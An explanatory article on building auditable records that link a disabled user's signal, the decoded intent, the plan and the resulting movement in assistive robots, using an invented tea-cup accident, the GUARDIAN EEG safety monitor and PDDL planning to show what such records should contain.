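# Auditable traces from user intent to plan to robot action in assistive robots

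## What the trace has to connect, and who reads it

An assistive robot helps a person with a disability do everyday things such as eating, drinking, dressing or getting about. An auditable trace is a set of linked records that lets someone work back from one of the robot's movements to the plan behind it, the goal behind the plan, and the user's signal that prompted it all. Many people who need these robots cannot use a keyboard or a joystick, so the software has to estimate what they want, and it is sometimes wrong.

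Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), in *Physically assistive robots*, cite an estimate of more than a billion people with significant disabilities. Researchers have long worked on arms mounted on wheelchairs. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives the typical case of a person with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who uses the arm to pick up a cup and drink without help. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes one team that has run its feeding robot in homes, offices and cafeterias, and another that had 11 older adults control a feeding robot named Obi by talking to a language model. Other robots move around the house, such as the four-legged one in an at-home case study reported in *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026). Its tasks ranged from fetching a water bottle to pouring water from a carafe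 and putting a straw in the glass.

Some users control a robot by gaze or by EEG (electroencephalography, the recording of brain activity by electrodes on the scalp). In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy volunteers chose the object by gaze and the action by imagining a movement, and used this combination for drinking, using a drawer and operating an oven. *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* (2026) describes a system that used EEG alone. It decoded the object to grasp with 40.23% accuracy and the place to put it with 62.59%, and the whole task succeeded 20.88% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, both readings would be right in about 25% of attempts, so most failures probably began with a misreading of the person and only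 a few with the arm, though an onlooker could not tell which.

### From signal to movement

*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) divides the route from person to movement into four stages: signal, intent, plan, and action. This division works for most assistive robots. The paper's system, GUARDIAN, is a safety monitor between an EEG decoder and a robot, and one pass through it goes roughly like this.

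The user chooses a command by imagining a movement of the left hand (grasp), right hand (release), feet (move) or tongue (rotate). Electrodes supply a short window of EEG, and a decoder, a small trained classifier, assigns a probability to each of the four commands. If the signal passes certain checks, the software converts the most probable command into a goal. A planner then looks for a symbolic plan, a sequence of named actions that leads from the current state to the goal. Each action has stated preconditions and effects. "Release", for instance, might have the precondition that the gripper holds something and the effect that it no longer does. The software then checks the plan as well, and the robot either carries out the next action or halts.

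Kim and Parker Jones ran the monitor on existing EEG recordings from nine healthy volunteers. The four decoders they tried picked the right command in 27% to 46% of test trials, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

The steps in other systems are spread unevenly across the four stages. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual brain-computer interface in five steps: recording, cleaning, feature extraction, translation into a command, and operation of the device with feedback to the user. The first three come before any command, so the "signal" stage includes a good deal of processing. Chen and colleagues warn that disturbances from muscles or nearby equipment that survive the cleaning can lead to a misread intent and an unintended movement.

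A system can also decode intent in parts. *NOIR 2.0* (2025) separately decodes which object the user wants to handle, how, and where. The user selects the object by concentrating on a flickering image, which strengthens the brain's response at the flicker frequency, and chooses how and where by imagining movements. Each action therefore depends on three decodings, any of which can be wrong.

The input can be language instead of brain activity. FEAST, a feeding system that *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* also describes, accepts a spoken or typed request, and a language model turns it into changes to a behaviour tree, a branching structure of tasks and conditions that serves as the plan. In the carafe task of *Beyond Cybathlon*, by contrast, the operator steered the robot directly and did the planning, so the two middle stages were almost empty. A trace should record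 that a stage was empty, because otherwise it looks the same as a lost record afterwards.

### Why a pile of logs is not a trace

A log is a time-ordered list of recorded events, which need not be related. In a trace, each record points to the one it came from, so a reader can follow an action back to the user's signal. Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data. For a decoded "release", it would include the stretch of EEG, the decoder version and the time. An explanation is a statement to a person about why the robot acted. It may be false, and one would check it against the trace. An audit is a systematic check of the records against a stated requirement, preferably by someone outside the team that built the robot.

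Even with complete, timestamped files of a robot's EEG, joint positions and motor currents, an investigator can establish only the order of events and has to guess which stretch of EEG led the gripper to open. Kim and Parker Jones cut their EEG into one-second windows that start every tenth of a second, so each instant falls into ten of them. The planner may also take a while to return a plan, and the gripper may be carrying out a step from an earlier command.

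The problem is worse when the user's signal is missing altogether. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a mock accident with a powered suit that reads the wearer's arm muscles through electrodes and drives the elbows. In the script, a warehouse worker wearing the suit gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, who falls and claims that the worker pushed him. The suit's recorder was meant to store 12 values once a second, including the muscle signals, the decisions that switched on the elbow motors, and the elbow positions, but a fault kept the muscle signals out of the record.

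The investigators, two volunteers who had not seen the script, found no arm movement at the time of the scuffle. That suggested the worker had not pushed, but they could not be confident without the muscle data. Even with that data, the recording might have been weak evidence, since a shove can last less than a second. When the worker fell in a second accident later in the exercise, every recorded value dropped to zero, so the suit had clearly lost power. The recorder was much more useful for diagnosing a fault in the machine than for establishing what the person had done.

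### The flight recorder as a model

The idea of a recorder for robots comes from aviation. Seven Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed between 1952 and 1954, killing 110 people, in several cases with no survivors or witnesses. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented*, David Warren, a fuel chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, proposed recording cockpit voices along with flight data after an inconclusive meeting about the crashes. He wanted the voices recorded because investigators often need to know what the pilots were experiencing and why they decided as they did. Australian authorities showed little interest at first. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, a judge ordered recorders for all future Australian aircraft after an unexplained crash at Mackay in 1960, and in 1967 Australia became the first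 country to require both voice and data recorders in major aircraft.

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should have the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal status. They argued that this record would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and hence to holding anyone accountable. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. Jirotka, writing later for the Bavarian research institute bidt, described the black box's contents as a time-stamped log of internal state, key decisions and sampled sensor data. She added that the box improves safety only as part of a social process of investigation, with human witnesses and experts.

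*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research on what an ethical black box must record, how often, over what period and with what privacy protections. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues proposed a draft open standard.

For a robot that takes spoken commands, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, want the recorder to keep both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's text. These records cover the first two stages of the chain and let an investigator check whether the software transcribed the command correctly. The EEG counterpart would be the raw recording and the decoder's probabilities, but it is weaker because nobody can recognise a command such as "rotate" by looking at an EEG recording, the way anyone can recognise a spoken command by playing back the audio.

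### Who reads a trace

The user is the first to read the trace and has the least time to read it. She wants to know what intent the robot has inferred, early enough to stop it. Chen and colleagues consider this feedback crucial to nearly every brain-computer interface because it shows the user whether the system inferred her intent correctly and lets her correct it. After an accident, she also wants to know whether she caused it.

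A carer or operator needs to know whether it is safe to carry on and whom to call. The 2020 paper on accident investigation describes a fictional case where this goes wrong. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Its recorder shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's sensor hub on and off for the past day, and that it had played several spoken requests for help with the problem. Rose most likely did not understand them, so she could not act on them. The fictional investigators recommend that the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead.

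To reproduce the fault and find out whether other robots have it, the manufacturer's engineer needs the raw inputs, the software versions and the settings. In GUARDIAN, operators can set the confidence thresholds that determine when the monitor intervenes, so the engineer also needs to know what the thresholds were that day and who had changed them.

Winfield and colleagues write in the same paper that accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. Their purpose is to learn, and aviation keeps their work separate from inquiries into blame so that people will speak openly. In practice, Rose's family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out anything about her case, and the manufacturer might lack the tools to investigate even if it wanted to.

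A regulator usually cares less about one accident than about the product. Did the robot, as sold, meet the standard that somebody certified it against, and do several incidents share a cause? (Some laws oblige makers to keep logs partly for this reason.)

These interests can conflict. A brain recording detailed enough for the engineer is also an intimate record of the user, and a manufacturer facing a claim might use it to argue that she gave the command herself.

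### The tea cup

In an invented example, a woman who cannot move her arms steers a robot arm by EEG. As in GUARDIAN, she has four commands (grasp, release, move, rotate) and gives them by imagining movement of her left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The arm is holding a cup of hot tea over her lap when the gripper releases it. She says she wanted the gripper to rotate.

Kim and Parker Jones list premature release among the harms that an unintended command could cause, so the accident is plausible. It could have happened in several ways. She may have clenched her jaw, and electrical noise from the muscle swamped the EEG. The EEG may have been clean, but the decoder picked the wrong command. The decoder may have correctly picked "rotate", but the planner chose to turn the cup by putting it down and gripping it again, with a wrong model of what was underneath. The gripper may have lost power.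 She may have been resting and not meant to do anything; *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026), which decodes the moment of commitment from brain, muscle and eye signals, treats false activations at rest as a separate safety problem. Or she may have imagined her right hand by mistake and now sincerely believe she didn't.

An investigator would want to tell these histories apart, and the questions fall out by stage.

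- On the signal: What did the electrodes pick up in the seconds before the gripper opened? Had one come loose, or had muscle noise got in? Is there any sign that she was trying to give a command at all?
- On the decoded intent: What probability did the decoder give to each of the four commands, and how close was "rotate" to "release"? Which version of the decoder was running, and when did someone last adjust it to her? Did a screen show her the chosen command, with time to cancel?
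- On the plan: What goal did the software set? Was the release itself the goal, or a step on the way to something else? What did the planner have on file about the cup, the tea and the space below? Which checks did the plan pass, and would a rotation have passed them too? (A full cup that turns over a lap also spills, so there may be a fault here whichever command she meant.)
- On the action: Did the controller order the gripper to open, or did it open without an order? Where was the arm at that instant, compared with where the plan had put it? Did anyone else, such as a carer with a remote control, send a command?

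The investigator also has to check whether the record of the gripper opening is linked to a particular plan, that plan to a particular decoded command, and that command to a particular stretch of EEG.

The file should also include her own account. In the exoskeleton exercise, the investigators interviewed everyone before they opened the data. The same order makes sense here, because her memory of what she imagined, and when, is better evidence if she has not yet seen the decoder's output.

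## Recording what the system took the user to want

The woman with the tea cup says she wanted the gripper to rotate. The robot can store only a decoder's estimate of what she wanted and the figures that led the software to act on that estimate. Kim and Parker Jones state that GUARDIAN, their safety monitor for EEG-controlled robots, produces auditable traces from intent through plan to action. They also publish its formulas and test results, so a reader can work out what such a record would contain and how far an investigator could rely on it.

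### How GUARDIAN decides whether to act

For each window of EEG, the decoder produces a posterior, the probabilities it assigns to the four commands given the signal. These add up to 1, and the decoder has no option for "no command", so even when the woman is resting, it divides all the probability among the four commands, and only the monitor's checks prevent a movement.

Decoders are often more confident than they should be, so the monitor first pulls the probabilities towards an even 25% each. If p(h) is the decoder's probability for command h, the adjusted probability q(h) is

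q(h) = α × p(h) + (1 − α) × 0.25

where the mixing weight α lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Kim and Parker Jones tried four decoders. They set α to 0.8 for EEGNet, a small neural network, and to 0.5 for a "Riemannian" decoder, which looks at how the signals at different electrodes vary together. The other two, a light convolutional network and a classifier called RealIntent that uses hand-picked features such as the power in each frequency band, got 0.6.

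The monitor then calculates the normalised entropy of the adjusted probabilities, a measure of how undecided they are:

H = −[sum over the four commands of q(h) × ln q(h)] ÷ ln 4

H is 1 when all four commands are equally likely and 0 when one command has all the probability. The monitor halts the robot when H is 0.75 or higher.

Suppose EEGNet gives "release" a probability of 0.70 and splits the rest evenly among the other three options. Mixing lowers the 0.70 to 0.61 and raises each of the others from 0.10 to 0.13. The entropy is then 0.79, which is too high for the command to pass, so the gripper stays shut. If EEGNet instead gives "release" 0.84 and again splits the rest evenly, the entropy after mixing is 0.65 and the command passes. In this example, EEGNet gave "release" 0.84 just before the cup fell.

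The rule is less strict than this suggests, because entropy depends on all four probabilities. If EEGNet gives "release" 0.70 and "rotate" the remaining 0.30, the entropy is 0.69 and the command passes. It would pass even if each had a probability of 0.50, which gives an entropy of 0.73. The check is therefore better at detecting uncertainty spread across several commands than a close contest between two, which is more worrying when one of the two would drop hot tea. An investigator also can't recompute the check's result from a log that contains only the winning command and its probability.

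One of two further checks on the signal is the oscillation index, which is the number of times the top command changed over the last ten readings, divided by nine. The monitor halts the robot if the index is 0.3 or more, which takes at least three changes. At 100 readings a second, ten readings cover only a tenth of a second, so the index can catch flicker in the decoder's output but not a user who slowly changes her mind.

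The artifact score is meant to catch muscle noise. For each of the 22 electrodes, the monitor measures the strength of the signal between 20 and 45 Hz in standard deviations from the user's baseline. It halts the robot if the average across electrodes is 2.5 or more. A clenched jaw disturbs many electrodes and may well trip this check. A single loose electrode probably won't, because it would have to be 55 standard deviations from its baseline if the others were at theirs. Kim and Parker Jones found the average robust in practice, and mention that one could use the worst electrode's score instead, with a different limit.

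If all three checks pass, the command goes on to the planner. If any of them fails, the robot holds its current state.

### How often a confident reading is right

Calibration is how well a decoder's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated decoder that puts "release" at 0.84 would be right about 84% of the time. In Kim and Parker Jones's calibration table, EEGNet's decisions were right 53% of the time both at that level of confidence and at 0.35. The 0.84 in the tea-cup record is therefore nearly worthless as evidence that the woman meant "release", though a reader who hasn't seen the table would take it as strong evidence.

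The 53% is only a rough guide, because the table also has groups of decisions with an average confidence of 0.07 and 0.17. The highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot be below 0.25, so Kim and Parker Jones may have computed the table over something other than the top choice.

Their summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the decisions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting larger groups more. A perfectly calibrated decoder scores 0. EEGNet scored 0.22, and the Riemannian decoder 0.41. A standard correction called temperature scaling, which divides a decoder's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, lowered these to 0.16 and 0.29. GUARDIAN's mixing step is a cruder correction. It lowers the 0.84 to 0.72, still far above 53%, and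 can never change which command ranks first.

Calibration also goes out of date. The Riemannian decoder had the best accuracy of the four on the validation data (58.7%) but reached 30.0% on the test data. Over a 50-minute test session, accuracy fell from 48.2% in the first ten minutes to 42.9% in the last ten, while the calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.25. An investigator would therefore want calibration figures for this user from close to the time of the accident. The manufacturer's figures for other people, or for the day it delivered the robot, could be misleading.

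### What the evaluation measured

Kim and Parker Jones used recordings from nine volunteers, who each did six runs of 48 trials on each of two days, for a total of 5,184 trials. In each trial, a tone sounded, an arrow showed the volunteer which movement to imagine, and the volunteer imagined it for about three seconds. The volunteers were not steering a robot and could not react to what the monitor did.

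The last column below is not in the paper. It is the score of a trivial monitor that halts every trial.

| Decoder | Decoder accuracy | Trials halted | Safety rate | Safety rate if every trial halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46.0% | 52.3% | 94.2% | 54% |
| Riemannian | 30.0% | 68.1% | 95.8% | 70% |
| Light convolutional network | 28.0% | 70.4% | 96.3% | 72% |
| RealIntent | 27.0% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 73% |

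The "safety rate" is the share of trials in which the monitor either halted the robot when the decoder was wrong or let the command through when the decoder was right. This differs from the share of trials in which nothing bad happened, which is what the name suggests. A monitor that always halts would never cause an unintended movement but would score only 54% to 73%, because it would also block every correct command.

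Scoring a monitor this way requires knowing what the user actually intended. In this dataset, the arrow shows that, or at least what the volunteer was supposed to be imagining. There is no arrow at home, so even if the woman had used GUARDIAN every day for a year and kept every log, nobody could compute its safety rate from those logs. They would contain the decoder's reading of each command but not what she had intended.

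The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. EEGNet was right in 46.0% of trials, the monitor let 47.7% through, and its decision to pass or halt a command was right in 94.2%, which implies that about 92% of the commands it let through were correct. But in the calibration table EEGNet was right at most 57% of the time at any confidence level, and the entropy check, the leading cause of halts, uses only the decoder's own probabilities. It is hard to see how the monitor could have picked out the correct commands so well. The paper also reports that a check on confidence alone scores 78.2% for EEGNet in one table and at most 56.7% in another.

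The published settings contradict the results for the Riemannian decoder. With α at 0.5, even complete certainty in one command becomes 0.625 for that command and 0.125 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.774. The entropy limit of 0.75 would therefore halt every trial, but Kim and Parker Jones report that 68.1% were halted. The decoders with α at 0.6 have the same problem to a lesser degree. Their readings need a confidence of at least about 0.90 to pass, and the paper's table of confidence thresholds shows that only 13% to 15% reach that level. The entropy check alone should then halt about 85% of trials or more, but the reported total is 70% to 71%.

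One possible explanation is that the monitor used the decoder's original probabilities, as a formula in an appendix suggests. Some of the Riemannian decoder's trials could then pass the monitor. But the reading of 0.70 for "release", which the main text's formula halts, could also pass, since its entropy without mixing is 0.68. The logged posterior, entropy and verdict from a few trials would show which formula the monitor used.

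In a separate test, Kim and Parker Jones added artificial noise to the EEG and found 98.1% correct interventions, compared with a safety rate of 36.5% on clean signals. The 36.5% figure is incompatible with the 94% to 97% they report elsewhere. They give a t-statistic of 3.283 for the improvement, but their inputs (a mean difference of 61.6, a standard deviation of 18.75 and nine subjects) give about 9.9. They seem to have left out the square root of nine. The correct value would make the improvement look more certain, but the reported p-value of 0.004 matches neither t-statistic in a paired test on nine people.

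The formulas are still a useful account of what an intent record could hold. The 94% to 97% figures should carry little weight until someone reproduces them. Kim and Parker Jones print no sample of an auditable trace and report no test in which a reader used one to explain an action. Kim's Oxford slides, *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces*, list audit logs for compliance among the system's practical advantages, again without showing one, and repeat the 2025 results unchanged.

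### An estimate is all the decoder can supply

Suppose the investigator of the tea-cup accident has a complete record showing "release" at 0.84, an entropy of 0.65 and no failed check. This record is consistent with the woman having imagined moving her right hand ("release"), but also with her having imagined moving her tongue ("rotate") or having thought about something else.

A better decoder would make errors less likely, but the posterior still wouldn't show which readings were wrong. Even with perfect calibration, 16 in every 100 readings at 0.84 would be wrong. A table of the decoder's typical confusions would help a little more. If this decoder often misclassified her imagined tongue movements as right-hand movements and rarely did the reverse, her account would be more plausible. Somebody would have to build that table in advance, from sessions in which the software told her what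 to imagine.

The alternative is to get more evidence from the user before the robot moves.

### Asking the user

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MindEye-OmniAssist*, describe a gaze-controlled robot that confirms what the user wants before acting. The user wears an eye tracker. A vision model finds the objects in view, and a trained network predicts whether the user means to do something with each one. A language model then receives the names of the chosen objects, such as coffee, cup and kettle, and suggests what the user might want. The system asks aloud, as a yes-or-no question, whether its guess is right. The user looks at the lower part of the scene to agree or the upper part to reject, and looking at the middle counts as neither.

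Five participants tried the system on 55 tasks, with up to three attempts at each. It recognised the intention in 52 tasks, made a suitable plan in 50 of those, and carried out 41 of the 50 plans. (The successes listed for the separate tasks add up to 43, so there is a small mistake somewhere.) Most of the failures were therefore in the movement, unlike in the EEG grasping system that failed in four attempts out of five.

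A recorded "yes" is much better evidence of what the user wanted than the decoder's posterior probability. Suppose the system misreads her answer 5% of the time, in either direction, and these errors are independent of the decoder's. Asking her to confirm each command would then raise the share of correct commands from 46% with EEGNet alone to about 94% among those with a recorded "yes". The investigator would also have the woman's own response to a specific question, instead of a classifier's reading of three seconds of EEG.

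That calculation depends heavily on the two kinds of error being unrelated. In MindEye-OmniAssist they might be related, because the same eye tracker detects both the choice and the answer. If its calibration drifts, both could be wrong. The system could also record a "yes" when a user glances down at the table instead of answering. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the tracker before each trial and whenever they noticed drift, but they don't report how often the system misread an answer.

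*NOIR 2.0* describes a way to take the answer from jaw muscle activity instead. The user tenses her jaw, and the software looks for the burst of activity in a half-second window and uses it to confirm or reject a selection. This worked every time in the paper's test, but the test had only one healthy participant, and the paper doesn't report the number of confirmations. The method would suit only people who can control their jaw. In GUARDIAN, a clenched jaw is noise that the artifact check has to catch, so a record needs to show whether the software treated a clench as an answer or as noise.

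Many designers would prefer not to ask users to confirm what they want, since asking takes time. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMMA, a gaze-controlled robot arm, and describes no confirmation step. The user looks at each relevant object for at least two seconds, and a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) infers the task. The best model the team tried inferred the right intent in 94% of 30 scenes they set up in the lab, and in 73% of 45 scenes from a collection of everyday robot recordings, where it only had to choose from a list of ten instructions. One of the six people in the user study kept looking at the robot itself, probably to see what it was doing, and a system that treats a long look as a request could misread that.

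Tay and colleagues compared GAMMA with a panel of on-screen buttons that the user operated by gaze to move the arm and open or close the gripper. The arm moved only while she kept looking at a button. GAMMA took less than half as much of the user's time, but four of the six participants preferred the panel, some because it gave them more direct control. The panel would also leave better evidence for an investigator. If the gripper opened because the user had looked steadily at the "open" button, the investigator would have to infer much less about what she wanted, although a log of button presses would not show what she was trying to achieve.

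### Making fewer decisions

GUARDIAN makes 100 decisions a second, any of which might have opened the gripper. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the goal once per task. Its encoder turns a short recording from electrodes in the motor cortex into 128 numbers. A learned policy (a trained network that maps observations directly to robot movements) receives those numbers at the start, then carries out the whole grasp using camera images and joint positions. The brain signals came from earlier recordings of monkeys reaching for targets, and the robot was a simulated arm, so here too there was no user who could change her mind.

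The encoder picked the correct direction out of seven in 90.6% of 449 test trials. In the first grasping test, the robot lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes. Each scene had three cubes, and the policy had been trained on every layout with each cube as the target, so the camera images did not indicate which cube was the goal.

Li and colleagues then replaced the brain signal with one from a trial with a different goal and changed nothing else. The robot lifted the original target in none of the 30 scenes. In 14 of them, there was no cube in the new direction, so failure was certain regardless of the signal's effect. In the other 16, the robot went for the newly indicated cube in 13 and lifted nothing in 3.

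This swap is a good test of a trace because it shows that the stored intent determined which object the robot took, and was not merely recorded at the time. After an accident, an investigator could run a similar test by feeding the stored goal and an altered one into a copy of the system and comparing the movements. A successful test would establish the link from decoded intent to action, but not whether the woman had that intent.

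The experiment is also relevant to how much of the decoder's output to keep. The policy completed 107 of 132 grasps when it received all 128 numbers, and 91 when it received only a label for the direction. This difference seems to come mostly from the format, because the policy did about as well with a fixed set of 128 numbers for each direction, averaged over training trials, as with the individual readings (83 against 80 of 102 grasps). But the label is probably not enough to replay one particular grasp. When Li and colleagues gave the same policy other brain recordings with the same goals, it completed 21 and 23 of the 30 grasps instead of 27.

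Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the system reads the user's goal only once and gets it wrong, the error lasts for the whole task. In the tea-cup case, the woman would need a separate way to stop the arm, and the record would need to show whether she had used it.

*NOIR 2.0* falls in between. The user selects an object, an action and a position, which together make up one step from a library of ready-made skills. At most four actions are offered at a time. A carer can understand a record such as "pick up the cup" much more easily than 128 numbers. Accuracy was 88% for the object and 61% for the action. If the errors are independent, both were right in about 54% of attempts, so users would have had to make many corrections with the jaw signal. Average task time fell from 14.7 minutes with the earlier NOIR to 8.3 minutes.

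The system can save more time by predicting the user's choice. After one demonstration, the vision-language model GPT-4o proposed the right object and action 83% of the time, which let the user skip those selections. A second model predicted the position correctly 67% of the time according to the paper's table, or 79% according to its text. With these predictions, the user's own time was 65% lower than with the first NOIR, although making tea took longer than without them (12.6 minutes against 8.9).

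When the user skips a selection, no decoded brain signal underlies the choice of object or action. The goal comes from a model's prediction of what people do next with a teapot, and the user at most accepted it. If the log entry is "pour tea" whether she selected it or the model proposed it, an investigator may attribute to her a decision that she only failed to reject.

The options also limit what the user can express. If the screen offers four actions and she wants a fifth, even the best decoder will record one of the four.

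### What an intent record should contain

The table lists the fields that follow from these cases, with invented entries for the tea cup.

| Field | What to store | Tea-cup entry |
|---|---|---|
| Signal reference | Start and end of the stretch of signal, and a link to the unfiltered recording | 14:02:07.3 to 14:02:08.3, 22 electrodes |
| Decoder version | A fingerprint of the trained network, the filter settings and the mixing weight | EEGNet, retrained for her on 3 March, α = 0.8 |
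| Full posterior | Every probability before mixing, and the value and limit of each check | Release 0.84, the others 0.053 each; entropy 0.65, limit 0.75 |
| Calibration | How often readings at this confidence were right for this user, and when somebody measured it | Right 53% of the time, measured that morning |
| Rejected alternatives | The options open to her, the proposals she refused and the readings the monitor halted | Grasp, move, rotate; two halted readings in the previous second |
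| Confirmation or veto | What the system showed or asked, how it sensed the reply and how long she had | Command on screen for half a second; no reply |

Most of these take little storage space. The unfiltered recording takes more and is the most personal, which raises the question of who may keep it. But the artifact check needs frequencies up to 45 Hz, and GUARDIAN's preprocessing removes everything above 30 Hz before the signal reaches the decoder. An investigator with only the filtered recording could not properly repeat the check for muscle noise.

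The signal reference has to be exact, and it is easy to get wrong, as Kim and Parker Jones's paper shows. They describe preprocessing with one-second windows, but their layer table for EEGNet lists an input of 1,001 samples, or about four seconds. A reading from a one-second window reflects only the last second before the gripper opened, while a reading from a four-second window might reflect an earlier command. If a new window starts only every tenth of a second, ten readings at 100 per second can include at most one change of window, so the oscillation check could never halt anything, although the paper reports that it did.

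A name such as "EEGNet" does not identify a decoder either. The paper gives the network 3,228 parameters in one place and 12,698 in another, and the layers in its table add up to 3,876. With a fingerprint of the trained network, an investigator can at least confirm that the copy she is testing is the one that ran. The calibration entry needs a date because a decoder's accuracy can drop on a later day. When Li and colleagues trained a decoder on three days of recordings and tested it on a fourth, accuracy was 71% to 87%, compared with 91% to 99% within a single day. Ten labelled trials per direction from the new day raised it to 83% to 91%.

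A missing veto is weak evidence that the woman accepted the command, because she may have been looking away, misunderstood what the screen showed or had too little time to react. Half a second is probably too short for someone who answers by EEG. The record should therefore include how long the command was displayed and how she could reply, as well as the reply itself.

The record should include the commands the system halted as well as those that led to a movement. Leaving out halted commands would drop between 52% and 71% of GUARDIAN's trials, and those could be the most informative ones. If the monitor had halted several readings of "rotate" in the seconds before it passed one "release", the woman's account would look much stronger. The record should also name the check that caused each halt. Kim and Parker Jones attribute 38.2% of EEGNet's halts to entropy and smaller shares to artifacts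 and oscillation, with failed plan checks the rarest cause. Those shares leave more than 40% of the halts unexplained, though they would account for roughly all the halts if they were shares of all trials.

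## Recording why a plan follows from the decoded intent

After GUARDIAN's decoder selects "release", the software must turn that word into a goal and find actions that reach it. In the tea-cup accident, the record of this step should show why the gripper opened over the woman's lap. This step is easier to check than the decoder's output because a planner uses written rules that anyone can read and run again.

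### What a planner works from

A symbolic planner describes the world as a state, which is a list of facts such as "the tea is on the counter" and "the hand is free". The planner treats any fact missing from the list as false. The goal is one or more facts that should be true at the end. An action's preconditions are facts that must be on the list before the action starts, and its effects add facts to the list or remove them.

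Most planners can read these in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A simple action for putting down a cup might look like this:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?c - cup ?s - surface)
  :precondition (and (holding ?c) (arm-over ?s))
  :effect (and (on ?c ?s) (hand-free)
               (not (holding ?c))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with a particular cup and surface. The robot can do this action only if it is holding the cup and its arm is over the surface. Afterwards, the cup is on the surface, the hand is free, and the robot is no longer holding the cup.

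Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots whose behaviour people can check, gives the standard rule for applying an action. If s is the set of true facts, an action can run when s contains all its preconditions, and the new state is

s′ = (s − the facts it makes false) ∪ the facts it makes true

A plan is valid if each action can run in the state left by the actions before it and the final state satisfies the goal. PDDL keeps the general rules in a domain file, and the objects, starting state and goal of one task in a problem file. A trace needs both files as well as the plan, because an investigator with only the plan could see what the robot set out to do but could not check whether the plan was valid.

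Treating missing facts as false simplifies planning but is risky for the user. If the camera misses the user's hand resting on the table, the state contains no fact about a hand, and the planner plans as if the table were clear. The record should therefore also show the source and time of each fact in the starting state.

### Why this step?

Suppose the arm is at the table, the tea is on the counter, and the goal is to have the tea on the table. The plan has four steps: move to the counter, grasp the tea, move to the table, and put the tea down.

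A causal link joins step A to a later step B when A makes true a fact that B needs, and no step in between makes it false again. The starting state can take the place of A, and the goal can take the place of B. The main links in this plan are:

- moving to the counter puts the arm over the counter, which grasping needs
- grasping puts the tea in the hand, which putting it down needs
- moving to the table puts the arm over the table, which putting it down also needs
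- putting it down puts the tea on the table, which is the goal

If the woman asks why the arm went to the counter, following the links forward gives the answer. The arm had to be there to grasp the tea, it had to hold the tea to put it down, and putting the tea down achieved the goal.

Software can work out the links afterwards by searching backwards from each precondition for the last step that made it true. But this requires the exact domain file that the robot used, so it is safer to store the links with the plan, where they take up almost no space. The links can also reveal unnecessary steps, which neither a later step nor the goal depends on. Planners that try to find a plan quickly instead of looking for the shortest one sometimes include such steps.

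### Why not another plan?

Someone who asks why a robot did something often has an alternative in mind. For example, if the arm carried the tea straight across the woman's lap, she might ask why it didn't go behind her chair. The causal links don't contain the answer, because they describe only the chosen plan.

One can answer by replanning under her constraint. The investigator takes the original domain and problem files, removes the move across the lap, and runs the planner again. (To force a step instead of forbidding it, one can invent a fact that only this step makes true, and add that fact to the goal.) Then she compares the two plans:

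- If no plan exists, the model contains no other way to the table, perhaps because nobody entered the route behind the chair.
- If the new plan is longer, the planner took the lap route because it was shorter, and nothing in the model counted against carrying hot tea over a person.
- If the new plan is just as short, the choice was arbitrary.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni proposed answering questions in this way, and Krarup and colleagues developed the method further. The answer is about the planner's model, and its reliability depends on how closely the rerun matches the original run. The trace should therefore include the planner's version, search settings and time limit. The time limit also matters because running out of time does not prove that no plan exists.

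*Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes an assistive robot that takes such questions in speech or text. In the paper's example, the robot plans to move a blue block to the table before it places a yellow ball on an orange block. A person might ask why it wants to pick up the blue block first, why it did not pick up a toy pig, or what would happen if it rolled the ball. To answer, the software finds the relevant rules and beliefs and puts them into sentence templates.

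Sridharan's robot keeps two kinds of entry in its history, facts it observed at a given step and actions it carried out at that step. Both would be useful in any trace. The software can compare what the model predicted with what the sensors found. If a predicted fact fails to appear, the action probably has an unlisted precondition, and if an unpredicted fact appears, the action probably has an unlisted effect. The robot learned from such mismatches, for example, that it cannot pick up an object while holding another.

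### From a command to a goal

All of these answers take the goal as given. GUARDIAN's published algorithm sets it in one line, with a function that takes the decoded command and returns a goal. Kim and Parker Jones do not explain how the function works. This matters because their "release" action has three blanks, for the robot, the item and the place, and an imagined movement of the right hand fills in none of them. If the robot is holding only one thing, the item is obvious, but the place is not.

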